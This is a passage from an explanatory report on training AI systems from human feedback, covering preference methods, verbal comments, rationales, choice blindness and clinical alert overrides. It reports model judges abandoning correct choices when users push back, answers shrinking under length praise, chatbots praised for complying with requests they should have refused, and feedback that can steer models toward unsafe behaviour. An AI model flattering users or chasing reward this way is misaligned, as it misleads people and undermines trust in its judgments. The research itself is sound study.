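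Approval can mislead too. Liu and colleagues found cases of users praising a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. In *Learning through Discernment*, a small model learned from simulated customers who could see the conversation but not whether the agent had completed their task. The component that interpreted their reactions did so correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for the model to learn from were failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. Interpreting the reactions better wouldn't have helped, because the customers didn't know the agent had failed.

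### Ways to learn from a comment

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) ranks training methods by how much of the comment they keep. Methods that discard the words are the easiest to fit into existing training.

**Turning comments into preferences.** A developer can pair a rejected answer with a revised one, label the revision as preferred, and train on the pair like any other comparison. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggested in 2024 that when a user rephrases a request, the answer to the new wording could be labeled as preferred, which assumes that it was better. Their simpler main experiment trained three models to imitate 8,448 answers that users had approved. A human judge preferred the trained models to the originals 69% to 81.5% of the time. But the originals had not been trained as chatbots, so imitating almost any decent chat answers might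 have produced much of that gain.

**Revising the answer and imitating the revision.** A model rewrites the rejected answer using the comment, and a model is then trained to produce the rewrite from the original request alone. This method uses the comment's content, but the rewrite may change much more than the comment asked for. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that correcting one fact can also alter an answer's organisation and style, which the model then learns as well. This is the same problem as reward misattribution, although no reward model is involved. The rewrite may also contain facts that the user mentioned only in the comment, in which case training teaches the model to guess those facts from the request.

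**Conditioning on the comment.** Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, object to scores because "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become 0.8. They put the comment in front of the request and train the model to produce the answer that received it. The model learns which answers attract which comments, so bad answers are useful examples too. When the model is in use, the developer puts praise in front of each request. If training works perfectly, the result is

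π(answer | request, comment) ∝ π_ref(answer | request) × P(comment | request, answer)

where π_ref is the model that produced the original answers. The last factor raises the probability of answers that would be likely to receive that comment.

That factor cancels when a comment is equally likely whatever the agent proposes, so "not until Friday" during a release freeze rightly leaves the model unchanged. A shortage of reviewing time is still a problem, as it was for interaction-grounded learning, because reviewers are more likely to write "no time for this" about a large patch.

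The experiments used reasoning problems, with comments from GPT-5-nano. On one set of mathematics problems, the trained model got 68.5% right when its answers were preceded by praise and 17.1% when they were preceded by harsh criticism, so it had learned what the comments meant. After further training on its own answers, it averaged 38.7% on five mathematics tests, against 38.4% for a standard method that used numerical scores from GPT-5-nano. Comments therefore did about as well as scores, but a score loses relatively little information in mathematics. Praise for concise answers led to shorter ones, which attracted more such praise, and the answers kept shrinking until the researchers removed comments about length.

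Methods that keep the whole comment also keep its mistakes. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn to follow criticism even when the criticism is wrong.

### Locating the fault with the user's next message

A method from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, uses the comment to work out which words of the original answer should change. It relies on the fact that a model can often correct itself after reading a complaint. For each exchange:

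1. The model reads the conversation so far, x, and writes an answer y. The system records the probability that the model gave to each token.
2. The user sends another message, o.
3. The system adds o to the original prompt, with a note that it is a future message that should guide the answer. The same model then recalculates the probability of each token in y. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. For each token yᵢ, the system computes Aᵢ = log [P(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)].
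5. Training makes tokens with a positive Aᵢ more likely and tokens with a negative Aᵢ less likely, given x alone.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.5 to 0.6 and cuts that of "water" from 0.6 to 0.03. A is then log 1.2 ≈ 0.18 for "YES" and log 0.05 ≈ −3.0 for "water". Nearly all the penalty falls on the surplus words, whereas a thumbs-down would have penalized "YES" too.

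The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations that others had selected for signs of feedback. Its win rate on one test of chat quality rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions from 83.9% to 85.0%. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains, and performance on hard mathematics and coding questions fell slightly. The method also adapted quickly to individual tastes. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time.

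This algorithm separates messages that bear on the answer from those that don't. When a user who had asked for an email next asked for 27 × 4, the values of A stayed close to zero. But it doesn't separate the four causes of rejection, and it suits some much better than others:

- Model error suits it best. The request already contained what the model needed, so the model can learn to use it. Omissions are harder to locate, because a missing function call has no token to penalise. The closest thing is the token at which the agent moved on too soon.
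- With missing context, the model reads the missing fact in step 3 but has to act without it after step 5. Suppose one customer in ten has an old server, and nothing in the request shows which. After reading the comments, the model would propose the upgrade with probability 0.01 for those customers and 0.9 for the rest (invented numbers). Training pulls the model towards both targets at once. If the targets stayed fixed, the best compromise would be to propose it with probability 0.82 for everyone. The agent then becomes less willing to upgrade modern servers and still breaks most of the old ones.
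- Differing values produce a similar compromise when the developer pools users. The method works well for one person's taste, as the simulated users showed, because all the comments then pull the same way.
- A constraint could go either way. The model may treat "we can't merge until Friday" as irrelevant to the upgrade's quality and learn nothing, or it may treat it as a reason not to have proposed the upgrade.

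Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish honest feedback from a user's attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Whom a comment applies to

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2026 study illustrates the problem of scope with a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. In the taxonomy, this is a correction with a fix. The correction is valid, but a model that learned from it to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta would serve most of them worse. The request left out a fact about this user, so the lesson applies only to this user, or to people who have said that they are vegan.

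To remove such cases, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash classify each piece of negative feedback by whether it would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. They counted factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and crucial omissions as relevant to everyone, but not personal tastes and circumstances. The model classified 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to everyone, so a system that applied every complaint to all its users would be wrong about half the time. A person who checked 165 of these classifications agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3% and didn't know the subject well enough to judge the rest. This person had read the model's classification and reasoning, which may have encouraged agreement.

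One message can also mix several scopes, so Li and colleagues split each comment into parts. A part is a *Fix* if it asks for a property that every answer fully satisfying the original request already has. If only some of those answers have the property, the part is a *Spec*, a refinement that suits some situations. Anything unrelated, contradictory or too vague is *Null*. For example, if one message corrects a fact, asks for an analogy from the kitchen and requests a poem about something else, the correction is a Fix, the analogy is a Spec and the poem is Null. Their system then trains separate components on the Fix and Spec parts, which is one way to keep a comment from being applied too broadly.

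This comes closer to separating the causes. A Fix is roughly a model error, since the request already implied the correction. But Spec covers both missing facts and personal tastes, and a fact that overturns the request could be lost altogether. For example, someone might ask an agent to upgrade a library and then mention a server that can't run the new version. Keeping the old version contradicts the request, so the system might well class the most important part of the comment as Null.

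### The dispute over how much feedback helps

Liu and colleagues tested the revise-and-imitate method. They collected requests whose answers had drawn negative feedback, and GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers either from scratch or using the user's comment. They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations at a time. GPT-4 scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 longer, harder questions from real users in WildBench.

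| Conversations | Trained model | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with comment | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the comments improved results in three of the four comparisons on short questions and worsened them in all four on the harder WildBench questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are mostly clear and complete, so a model that has learned to guess unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely. Training a model to answer "give me a pasta recipe" with the vegan recipe would likely teach it to guess in this way, and the study did not filter out comments that reveal unstated wishes.

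Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in 2026 that the feedback was good and the evaluation was at fault. For each of 1,000 real feedback comments that had passed their filter, they asked the large and small models to revise the answer with and without the comment. One model judge read the comment and decided whether each revision addressed it. Another compared the two revisions without seeing the comment.

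| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Issue resolved without the comment | 70% | 26% |
| Issue resolved with the comment | 89% | 53% |
| Comparison judge preferred the revision made with the comment | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Comparison judge preferred the revision made without it | 55.4% | 51.8% |

They then kept only the cases in which the revision made with the comment resolved the issue and the other revision did not. The comparison judge chose the resolved answer in 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

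The resolution figures for real feedback are weaker evidence than they look. When people checked a sample of 63 verdicts, their agreement with the judge had a kappa of only 0.24. Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly all the verdicts are the same, but a value this low gives little reason to trust the exact percentages. The judge also assessed whether a revision had dealt with the comment, and only one of the two revisions came from a model that had been given the comment. Part of the gain therefore shows that models do as users ask, which is not quite the same as giving better answers. When a user wrote only "that's wrong", the judge had no reliable way to tell whether the revision was right.

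The low agreement also weakens the result about the comparison judge. If the resolution judge was often wrong about which answer had resolved the issue, some of the comparison judge's apparent mistakes were not mistakes.

The planted errors provide better evidence, because the researchers knew what was wrong and people agreed closely with the resolution judge (kappa of 0.81). In the 205 cases where the large model removed the error only with the comment's help, the comparison judge preferred the corrected answer 54.6% of the time and the faulty one 39.0%. Yet the same judge almost always preferred an original answer to a copy with a planted error. It could detect the error when the answers were otherwise alike, but often missed it, or gave it too little weight, when they also differed in other ways. The revisions made without comments contained more style changes, which may have interfered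 with its judgments.

Liu and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. When a reward model compared GPT-4o-mini's answers without the user's comment, it preferred the answer written with the comment only 19% of the time. Including the comment raised this to 48%. Hiding the comment had therefore put those answers at a large disadvantage, but even with it included, the reward model preferred them only about as often as the answers written without it.

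A judge's failure to notice particular fixes also doesn't easily explain the drop on WildBench, where the models answered new questions that nobody had commented on. The 2026 study trained no models, so it can't show whether the benefit of feedback persists after training. Kleine Buening and colleagues did train on real conversations, and found gains on tests that also rely largely on model judges. They used different models and tests, so the results can't be compared directly, but their success suggests that some of Liu and colleagues' losses came from imitating whole rewritten answers. A fairer test would use both methods to train models only on comments that apply to everyone, then have people who know the subject check whether the models still make the errors users complained about.

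## Asking people for their reasons

Most rejections come without a comment, so a developer who wants to know the reason usually has to ask. The answer is a *rationale*, the reason a person gives for a verdict, which may not be what caused the verdict.

Suppose the maintainer has just closed the library upgrade. The developer could ask why in at least four ways:

- Free text: "Why did you close this?" The maintainer can give a reason that nobody anticipated, but can also type "no".
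- A menu: "Faulty, unwanted, no time, other." One click is enough and the answers are easy to count, but the menu holds only the reasons its designer thought of.
- Marking features: "Which of these mattered: the size of the change, the library, the tests?" This shows what to blame but not always why. A maintainer who ticks "the library" may be thinking of the customer's old server or may just dislike new libraries.
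- A contrast between two causes: "If the release freeze ended today, would you merge this unchanged?" A yes points to the freeze, and a no to something else.

The last question asks the maintainer directly for the answer to the counterfactual test for a constraint. The developer can check that answer by resubmitting the upgrade after the freeze, but must already have guessed one of the likely causes to ask the question. The studies below mostly cover the first three methods, so the case for contrastive questions rests more on argument than on experiment.

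### What doctors write when software makes them explain

Hospitals have collected reasons for rejections on a huge scale. Drug-ordering software may warn a doctor about an allergy, a dose or a drug interaction, and a doctor who overrides the warning often has to give a reason. These warnings mostly come from hand-written rules rather than trained models, but the doctor's position is much like the maintainer's.

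*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a warning about patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared. The response menu let them say they would repeat the measurement, order a different dose, talk to the patient or review the chart, or they could choose "other". The named options all describe what the doctor will do next, and none lets the doctor say that the warning is wrong.

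Doctors also typed 98 comments, and these contain objections of every kind:

- "Does not have CKD" (chronic kidney disease) reports an error.
- "angioedema to ACE!" reports a dangerous swelling after an earlier drug of the recommended type. The software adjusted its advice for recorded allergies, so this fact was presumably missing from the allergy list.
- "pt is elderly and within range of SBP <160" applies a different standard for acceptable blood pressure.
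- "Never met him yet. This field is too early" concerns timing. The warning appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart and blocked further work until the doctor responded.

A developer who saw only the menu answers would have learned none of this.

Free text fails in a different way, because most people leave it blank. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.2 million overrides of medication warnings in two Saudi hospitals. In 37.7% of them the doctor chose the menu option for giving no reason, and in 43.3% the doctor chose "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the warning. Doctors typed something in 0.3% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". Yet when two pharmacists reviewed 307 overrides, spread across the types of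 warning, they judged 79.5% appropriate. Many of these doctors probably had good reasons and saw no point in recording them.

A few informative comments can still be very useful. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 warning rules that had each drawn at least ten comments at an American hospital network. It checked a sample of the complaints against patients' records and the rules' logic, and found that 62 rules had misfired at least once and another 13 ignored relevant information in the chart. One rule recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the software filed carvedilol under a different drug class. A doctor had pointed this out in a comment ("He is on beta blocker!"), but nobody had been reading the comments.

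The tone of doctors' comments on a rule helped predict whether it was faulty, but how often they commented did not. The researchers ranked the rules by the share of comments with irritated words or punctuation, and 16 of the top 20 were faulty, compared with about 12 in a random 20. The comments were so useful partly because a person investigated each complaint. An investigator can find a broken rule from one accurate comment among fifty, whereas a system that trains on all fifty needs most of them to be right.

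### Asking which features mattered

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested the third method in a simulated foraging task. Each mushroom has six features, such as colour, shape and smell, and a scoring rule determines which of two mushrooms is better. The person picks a mushroom, says which one is better on each feature, and names the features that decided the choice. The learner assumes that any feature the person did not name was irrelevant to that comparison.

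This assumption lets the learner create extra training data. Suppose two mushrooms differ in all six features and the forager mentions only colour. The learner can swap the other five features between the mushrooms in any combination and keep the same verdict, which turns one comparison into 2⁵ = 32.

Reward models trained this way became accurate after fewer comparisons than models trained on choices alone. The advantage was largest when few features mattered, since that left more irrelevant features to swap. It also held when real people described the flights they were told to prefer and GPT-4 converted their descriptions into lists of relevant features.

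The researchers then tried the mushroom task with 36 people, 12 for each kind of question. Those who answered the full set of questions did not take significantly longer than those who only picked a mushroom, and were no more frustrated. But a third group, who compared the features without describing which ones mattered, took longer and reported more frustration, even though they had less to do than the first group. With only 12 people in each group, this odd pattern may well be due to chance, so the study is weak evidence that the extra questions add no time or frustration.

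Peng and colleagues had also given the participants the scoring rule, so they knew exactly which features mattered. A maintainer has no such rule. People also often stop after giving one sufficient reason, which makes the learner's assumption about unmentioned features false. The matplotlib maintainer had two independent reasons for closing the agent's proposal. If he had mentioned only the rule about human oversight, the learner would have generated a false comparison in which he accepted a supervised patch for an issue he was saving for beginners.

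### Training on written reasons

Rationales can also go directly into the training of a language model. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, started from direct preference optimisation, a method that skips the reward model and adjusts the language model itself until it favours the preferred answers. They added a second task, which is to explain each preference:

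loss = −log σ(gap) − γ × log P(rationale | request, preferred answer, rejected answer)

The gap measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The second term shrinks as the model becomes more likely to produce the recorded rationale, and γ sets its weight.

After ordinary training on 9,000 pairs, the model's answers beat those of its starting version about 60% of the time, according to GPT-4o. When the training included rationales, the model reached that level after 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. On the same dataset, the model trained with rationales gave answers less than a fifth as long as the ordinarily trained model's, and it did slightly better on trivia questions.

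However, a small language model wrote these reasons, not a person. It was given the two answers and the verdict, and produced a plausible explanation. The experiment therefore shows that plausible explanations make training more efficient, and they don't have to be true to do so. Some of the gain may also come from the explaining model's own standards for a good answer. Its more general rationales often mentioned clarity and conciseness, which probably contributed to the shorter answers.

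The paper's theoretical analysis has the same limitation. It finds that rationales help when they predict the verdict well and contain little else. A reason someone invents afterwards to fit the verdict can easily meet both conditions.

By one measure, training a model on wrong reasons is much worse than training it on none. When Just and colleagues shuffled the rationales among the examples, the resulting model won less than 1% of its comparisons with a model trained on the original rationales. When they reversed the rationales' meaning, it won 10%. A model trained without rationales lost only about 60% of the time to one trained with proper rationales.

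Later work has kept the machine-written reasons but filtered them. *RationalRewards* (2026), which trains reward models for generated and edited images, had a larger model explain existing human choices, then kept only the explanations that predicted those choices, about 72% of them. The method needed 10 to 20 times less data, which the paper attributes to the larger model's existing knowledge. The filter checks that an explanation is consistent with the person's choice, so an explanation can pass without being the person's reason.

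*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a use for written reasons that depends less on whether they are true. In its early experiments, mixing pairs that reflected opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant features such as text format. Recording the basis for each preference in advance let the developers separate conflicting pairs and improved the labels that language models produced.

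### Reasons for choices people never made

Psychologists have long doubted that people can report the causes of their own decisions. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts two of the best-known experiments. Nisbett and Wilson showed people four identical pairs of stockings, and people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people instead described nonexistent differences between the stockings. Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose between faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made. This failure to notice is called *choice blindness*. People noticed more often, in a third to a half of trials, when the experimenters had altered their answers to moral and political questions.

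Wu tested whether the same thing happens when people rate AI outputs. Fifty annotators recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset that developers use to train reward models. After some of the choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. Four times per person, Wu showed the answer they had rejected. The page did not show the other answer or indicate whether this one had been on the left or the right.

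The annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% passed without an objection, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. Their written reasons break down as follows:

| What the reason referred to | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself ("This is not the answer I selected") | 18 | 9.0% |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer that Wu had swapped in | 42 | 21.0% |
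| Neither ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

One annotator had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, the annotator praised it for "specific and accurate information". The annotator was clearly inventing a reason for a choice they never made, but only 21% of the reasons were like this. A larger group missed the swap, or at least did not mention it, and still gave reasons that fitted their real choice. Of the 111 reasons left after excluding objections and vague replies, 69 (62%) referred to the answer the annotator had actually chosen.

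The 91% therefore measures how rarely people object, and it greatly overstates how often they make up reasons. Some people may also have noticed a swap and kept quiet. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

The experiment shows that some people can give a reason for a choice they didn't make. Reasons written after an unnoticed swap were about as long as ordinary ones and took about as long to write, so a developer could not pick them out by length or speed. The experiment doesn't show that people's reasons for their real choices are false.

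A maintainer would probably do better than these annotators. The sample was small, the texts were unfamiliar, and the annotators' choices had no consequences. Their preferences may also have been weak, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who has maintained a project for years and closes an upgrade to protect a customer will probably remember why. The page also misled people about what they had chosen, which an ordinary form would not do. Language models mostly sorted the reasons, though Wu checked the results by hand.

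Wu suggests having people commit to explicit criteria before they decide. If a maintainer has already written "nothing over 400 lines this month", that reason can't be an afterthought, and a developer can check it against the patch. Keeping the rejected output on the screen while asking would also help. So would asking for the specific passage or line, since more than a third of the annotators' reasons could have applied to almost anything.

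### Model judges and corrupted labels

Developers might hope to avoid these problems by using language models as judges. Wu had 15 models compare 200 pairs of answers and explain their choices, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. But when Wu instead described the choice correctly, argued that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. (This figure covers 13 models, because a coding error spoiled the test for two.)

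A model can detect the false claim by rereading its own earlier message. When that message contained only the choice, without an explanation, four models became significantly easier to mislead, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost never accepted the false claim. The models in this test are well behind current models, so the rates matter less than the contrast between the two tests. A model that reliably remembers its choice may still abandon it when a user pushes back, and its explanation will then change too.

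Wu also trained reward models on 160,800 human comparisons after reversing a known share of them at random. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved in a small model when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and in a larger model when 32.6% were wrong. Yet the small model's accuracy on clean test pairs fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of the labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%.

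The Bradley-Terry formula explains much of this. Suppose people prefer answer a to answer b 80% of the time (an invented figure). The fitted score gap is then log(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. If 20% of the labels flip at random, answer a wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the recorded comparisons, and the gap shrinks by nearly half, to log(0.68/0.32), about 0.75. Answer a still scores higher, so measured accuracy doesn't change. Random errors reverse the ranking only if they affect more than half the labels, although with limited data they also make the scores noisier.

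Real mistakes are unlikely to be random. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the training signal almost disappeared, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The language models were also easier to mislead when their preferences were weak. If the same holds for people, their mistakes will be concentrated in close comparisons, where they do the most harm.

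Wu then used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random ones, although the model's own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Both results are unsurprising, since labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, and the highest of 64 scores will nearly always exceed the highest of two, whatever the scores measure. A developer therefore can't use a reward model's own scores to check whether it learned from good labels.

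Wu swapped the answers after people had chosen, so an ordinary system would have recorded their choices correctly. These experiments therefore don't show that 91% of labels, or any other share, are wrong in practice. But a developer who asks people for their reasons may get a wrong reason for a correct label.

### Checking reasons against the chart

Medicine also allows a more direct test, because a patient's record often shows whether the doctor's stated reason was true. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) reviewed 496 drug interaction warnings that clinicians had overridden, eight from each of the 62 clinicians in their sample who overrode most often. They judged 338 of the overrides appropriate and checked those patients' charts for evidence of the reason the clinician had given.

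*Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined alert overrides that staff blamed on the software. Intensive-care staff chose "Inaccurate warning" for only 268 of 26,501 overrides, and reviewers assessed the 93 that concerned doses, allergies or drug interactions.

| Stated reason | Study | Cases the review supported |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | Slight and colleagues | 43 of 121 (35.5%) |
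| Will adjust dose as recommended | Slight and colleagues | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | Slight and colleagues | 63 of 78 (80.8%) |
| Inaccurate warning | *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts* | 61 of 93 (66%) |

The first two reasons are promises. A doctor who meant to order a blood test and forgot gave a sincere reason, so the low figures don't prove that doctors were hiding something. But "will monitor" is also the easiest option to click. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, found that it was one of the two most common reasons for overriding alerts. The other was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, which may have proved true more often because it is a claim about the past.

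Complaints of inaccuracy were more reliable for some types of warning than for others. Reviewers agreed with 40 of 48 overrides of allergy warnings and 21 of 30 about doses, but with none of the 15 about drug interactions. All 15 interactions were real, and the reviewers counted any risk of harm, however rare. The staff may have thought that close monitoring in intensive care made the risk acceptable. If so, they chose the option for model error when they actually objected to the software's standard for what deserves a warning.

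An override can also be right when the clinician gives no reason. Slight and colleagues found 80 cases in which the clinician had chosen "other" and typed nothing. For 70 of them, the notes contained a possible reason, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. A developer may therefore learn more from searching the record than from adding a compulsory question. But a reason that reviewers find afterwards in a long chart may not be the one the doctor had in mind.

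### What stops people giving useful feedback

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, looked into why people who give colleagues good feedback rarely do so for chatbots. They relay a count of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 3.89% contained feedback, much of it as vague as "The flow is not natural". (Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback in about a third of the conversations they read by hand, so the rate depends heavily on what counts and who is looking.)

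Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to giving feedback. Roughly, people may not share an understanding of the task with the chatbot (common ground), or may be unable to check an answer (verifiability), put their objection into words (communication) or supply enough detail (informativeness). The researchers then built a version of the ChatGPT interface with six aids aimed at these barriers, and 20 people each did one task with it and one with the ordinary interface. The aids led to more frequent and better feedback. This is encouraging, but the study was small and participants knew they were trying out an interface.

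The four barriers need different remedies. A menu helps someone who can't find the words, and a request for detail helps someone who has been too brief. Neither helps a person who can't tell whether the answer is right, and that person will probably guess if asked for a reason. A developer would do better to show a maintainer the test results before asking why they think an upgrade is broken.

Sharma and colleagues cite research on organisations which found that people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort and the social downsides. A doctor who has never seen a comment lead to a change has little reason to write another one. Aaron and colleagues' hospital network now sends each day's new comments to the team that maintains the rules, which at least makes a change possible.

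### When asking pays

Asking isn't always worthwhile, because it takes the person's time and the answer may be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 55% chance model error caused a rejection. The loss is 10 for updating the system when there was no error, 4 for failing to update when there was one, and 1 for asking. If the developer asks, they do whatever the answer implies.

| Policy | Expected cost |
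|---|---|
| Always update | 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 |
| Never update | 0.55 × 4 = 2.2 |
| Ask, if answers are 80% reliable | 1 + 0.55 × 0.2 × 4 + 0.45 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.34 |
| Ask, if answers are 90% reliable | 1 + 0.55 × 0.1 × 4 + 0.45 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.67 |

Although an error is more likely than not, never updating is better than always updating, because a wrong update is so much worse than a missed one. Asking is better than both only if the answers are at least about 82% reliable.

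The medical figures suggest that developers shouldn't take this for granted. These figures measure how often a stated reason was right, while the table needs how often people answer correctly when a given cause is at work, so they can't go straight into the table. They can still inform the decision that follows an answer. With these losses, an update is worthwhile only if the probability of error is above 10/14, or about 71%. With 80% reliable answers, a maintainer who reports an error is right 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.09) = 83% of the time, so the developer should update. If such reports were right only 66% of the time, like the complaints of inaccurate warnings, the developer should leave the system alone even after hearing that it was at fault, and asking would have been a waste.

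The direction of the mistakes matters too. If a person denies a real error with probability m and reports a nonexistent one with probability f, the loss from asking is 1 + 2.2m + 4.5f, so false reports of error do about twice as much damage as false denials. If m is 30% and f is 10%, the loss is 2.11 and asking is worthwhile. If m is 10% and f is 30%, the loss is 2.57 and asking isn't worthwhile. This favours questions that make it easy to admit to a constraint, such as the one about merging after the freeze, over "What was wrong with this?", which presumes a fault.

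The starting probability also affects whether asking is worthwhile. Even with perfectly reliable answers, asking has a higher expected loss than never updating when the probability is below 25%, and a higher expected loss than always updating when it is above 90%. Asking helps most at about 71%, where never updating and always updating have the same expected loss. At that probability, asking reduces the expected loss from 2.86 to 2.14 even if answers are only 80% reliable.

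One answer can also explain several rejections. If the maintainer closed three upgrades for the same reason, never updating gives a total loss of 6.6, while asking once with 80% reliability gives 1 + 3 × 1.34 = 5.02. But a wrong answer would affect all three cases, so it makes sense to check it against another source, such as the release calendar.

The calculation treats the burden of answering and the reliability of the answer as fixed, but both probably get worse when questions are more frequent. The Saudi doctors faced a prompt at each of 4.2 million overrides and mostly clicked past it. A developer who asks about every closed pull request should expect the same, and would probably learn more from a few well-chosen questions a month.

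## Choosing which part of the system to change

Once a developer has settled on a probable cause, they still have to decide what to change. Each cause suggests a different target:

| Cause | What to change | In the library example |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Weights or tools | Give the agent a tool that finds every call to a renamed function |
| Missing context | Instructions or knowledge base | Record that one customer's server can't load the new version |
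| Differing values | A user profile or a stated policy | Note that this maintainer prefers old libraries, or write down when the project upgrades |
| Human constraint | Timing, size or format of the work | Submit the same upgrade after Friday |
| Unknown | Nothing lasting | Leave the upgrade closed and keep the record |

In each case, changing the target would have prevented the rejection while affecting little else, unlike training the weights on the closure caused by the old server.

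The match handles the four original histories well, but slightly different ones break it:

- Many developers can't change the weights, because another company owns the model. After the half-finished rename, they can still tell the agent to run the tests before it submits anything. That is a change of instructions that fixes a model error.
- If the maintainer hasn't heard about the security hole, the knowledge base needs no correction. The agent should mention the hole in the first line of its proposal, so here missing context calls for a change of format.
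- Facts expire. When the customer replaces the old server, the note about it will block upgrades for no reason unless it has a review date.
- A profile works for one maintainer, but two who share a codebase need a policy.
- When a rejection has two sufficient causes, as in the matplotlib case, one change is not enough.
- Changing nothing is sensible after one unexplained closure but not after twenty in a row. The agent should then stop sending upgrades until somebody has asked why.

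It seems best to start with the narrowest change that would have prevented the rejection, and to widen it if the same fault turns up elsewhere. For example, if an agent misses renamed calls in ten projects, better tools or training would help more than a note for each project.

### Tracing a complaint to its source

Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a system from Amazon that looks for the faulty source automatically. It covers only what an agent reads, such as instructions, knowledge-base entries, tool descriptions and written procedures. It has four steps:

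1. Detect dissatisfaction. A language model reads the full record of a session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and looks for signs such as a thumbs-down, a correction or a repeated request.
2. State the gap between what the user expected and what they received.
3. Trace backwards. A model reads the record from the final answer to the original request, and picks the earliest step whose content conflicts with what the user expected.
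4. Check the source. Another agent treats that step as a hypothesis. It opens the suspected file, searches for a more authoritative one and compares them. It then proposes to create, update or delete something, or to do nothing, and a person reviews the proposal.

In the paper's main example, a clerk asks an agent to validate a $45,000 invoice from a consultancy. The agent follows a written procedure that allows ordinary approval below $50,000, and the clerk pays. Auditors then object because a newer policy requires the procurement office to review such invoices above $25,000. The system works back from the clerk's complaint and finds a misdirected search and two database results whose warnings the agent ignored. It attributes all three errors to the outdated procedure. It finds the newer policy, confirms that this policy replaces the old limit, and proposes an update to the procedure.

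In tests on 60 failures, the system identified the correct step 72.7% of the time. In 82% of cases, it proposed the right kind of change to the right file. The paper calls this "fix effectiveness", but nobody applied the fixes and ran the agent again. On ten of the longest records, the system identified the correct step only 40% of the time.

Reading the sources mattered most for faults in the knowledge base. A user's correction looks much the same whether the system needs to add a missing entry or edit a wrong one. The system chose the right fix in 33% of cases without reading the sources and 83% after reading them. These percentages probably rest on very few cases. The dataset has 23 such faults, so being right on only 33% of them would mean about 15 mistakes. But the version that didn't read the sources was right 90% of the time overall, which allows at most 6 mistakes in 60 cases.

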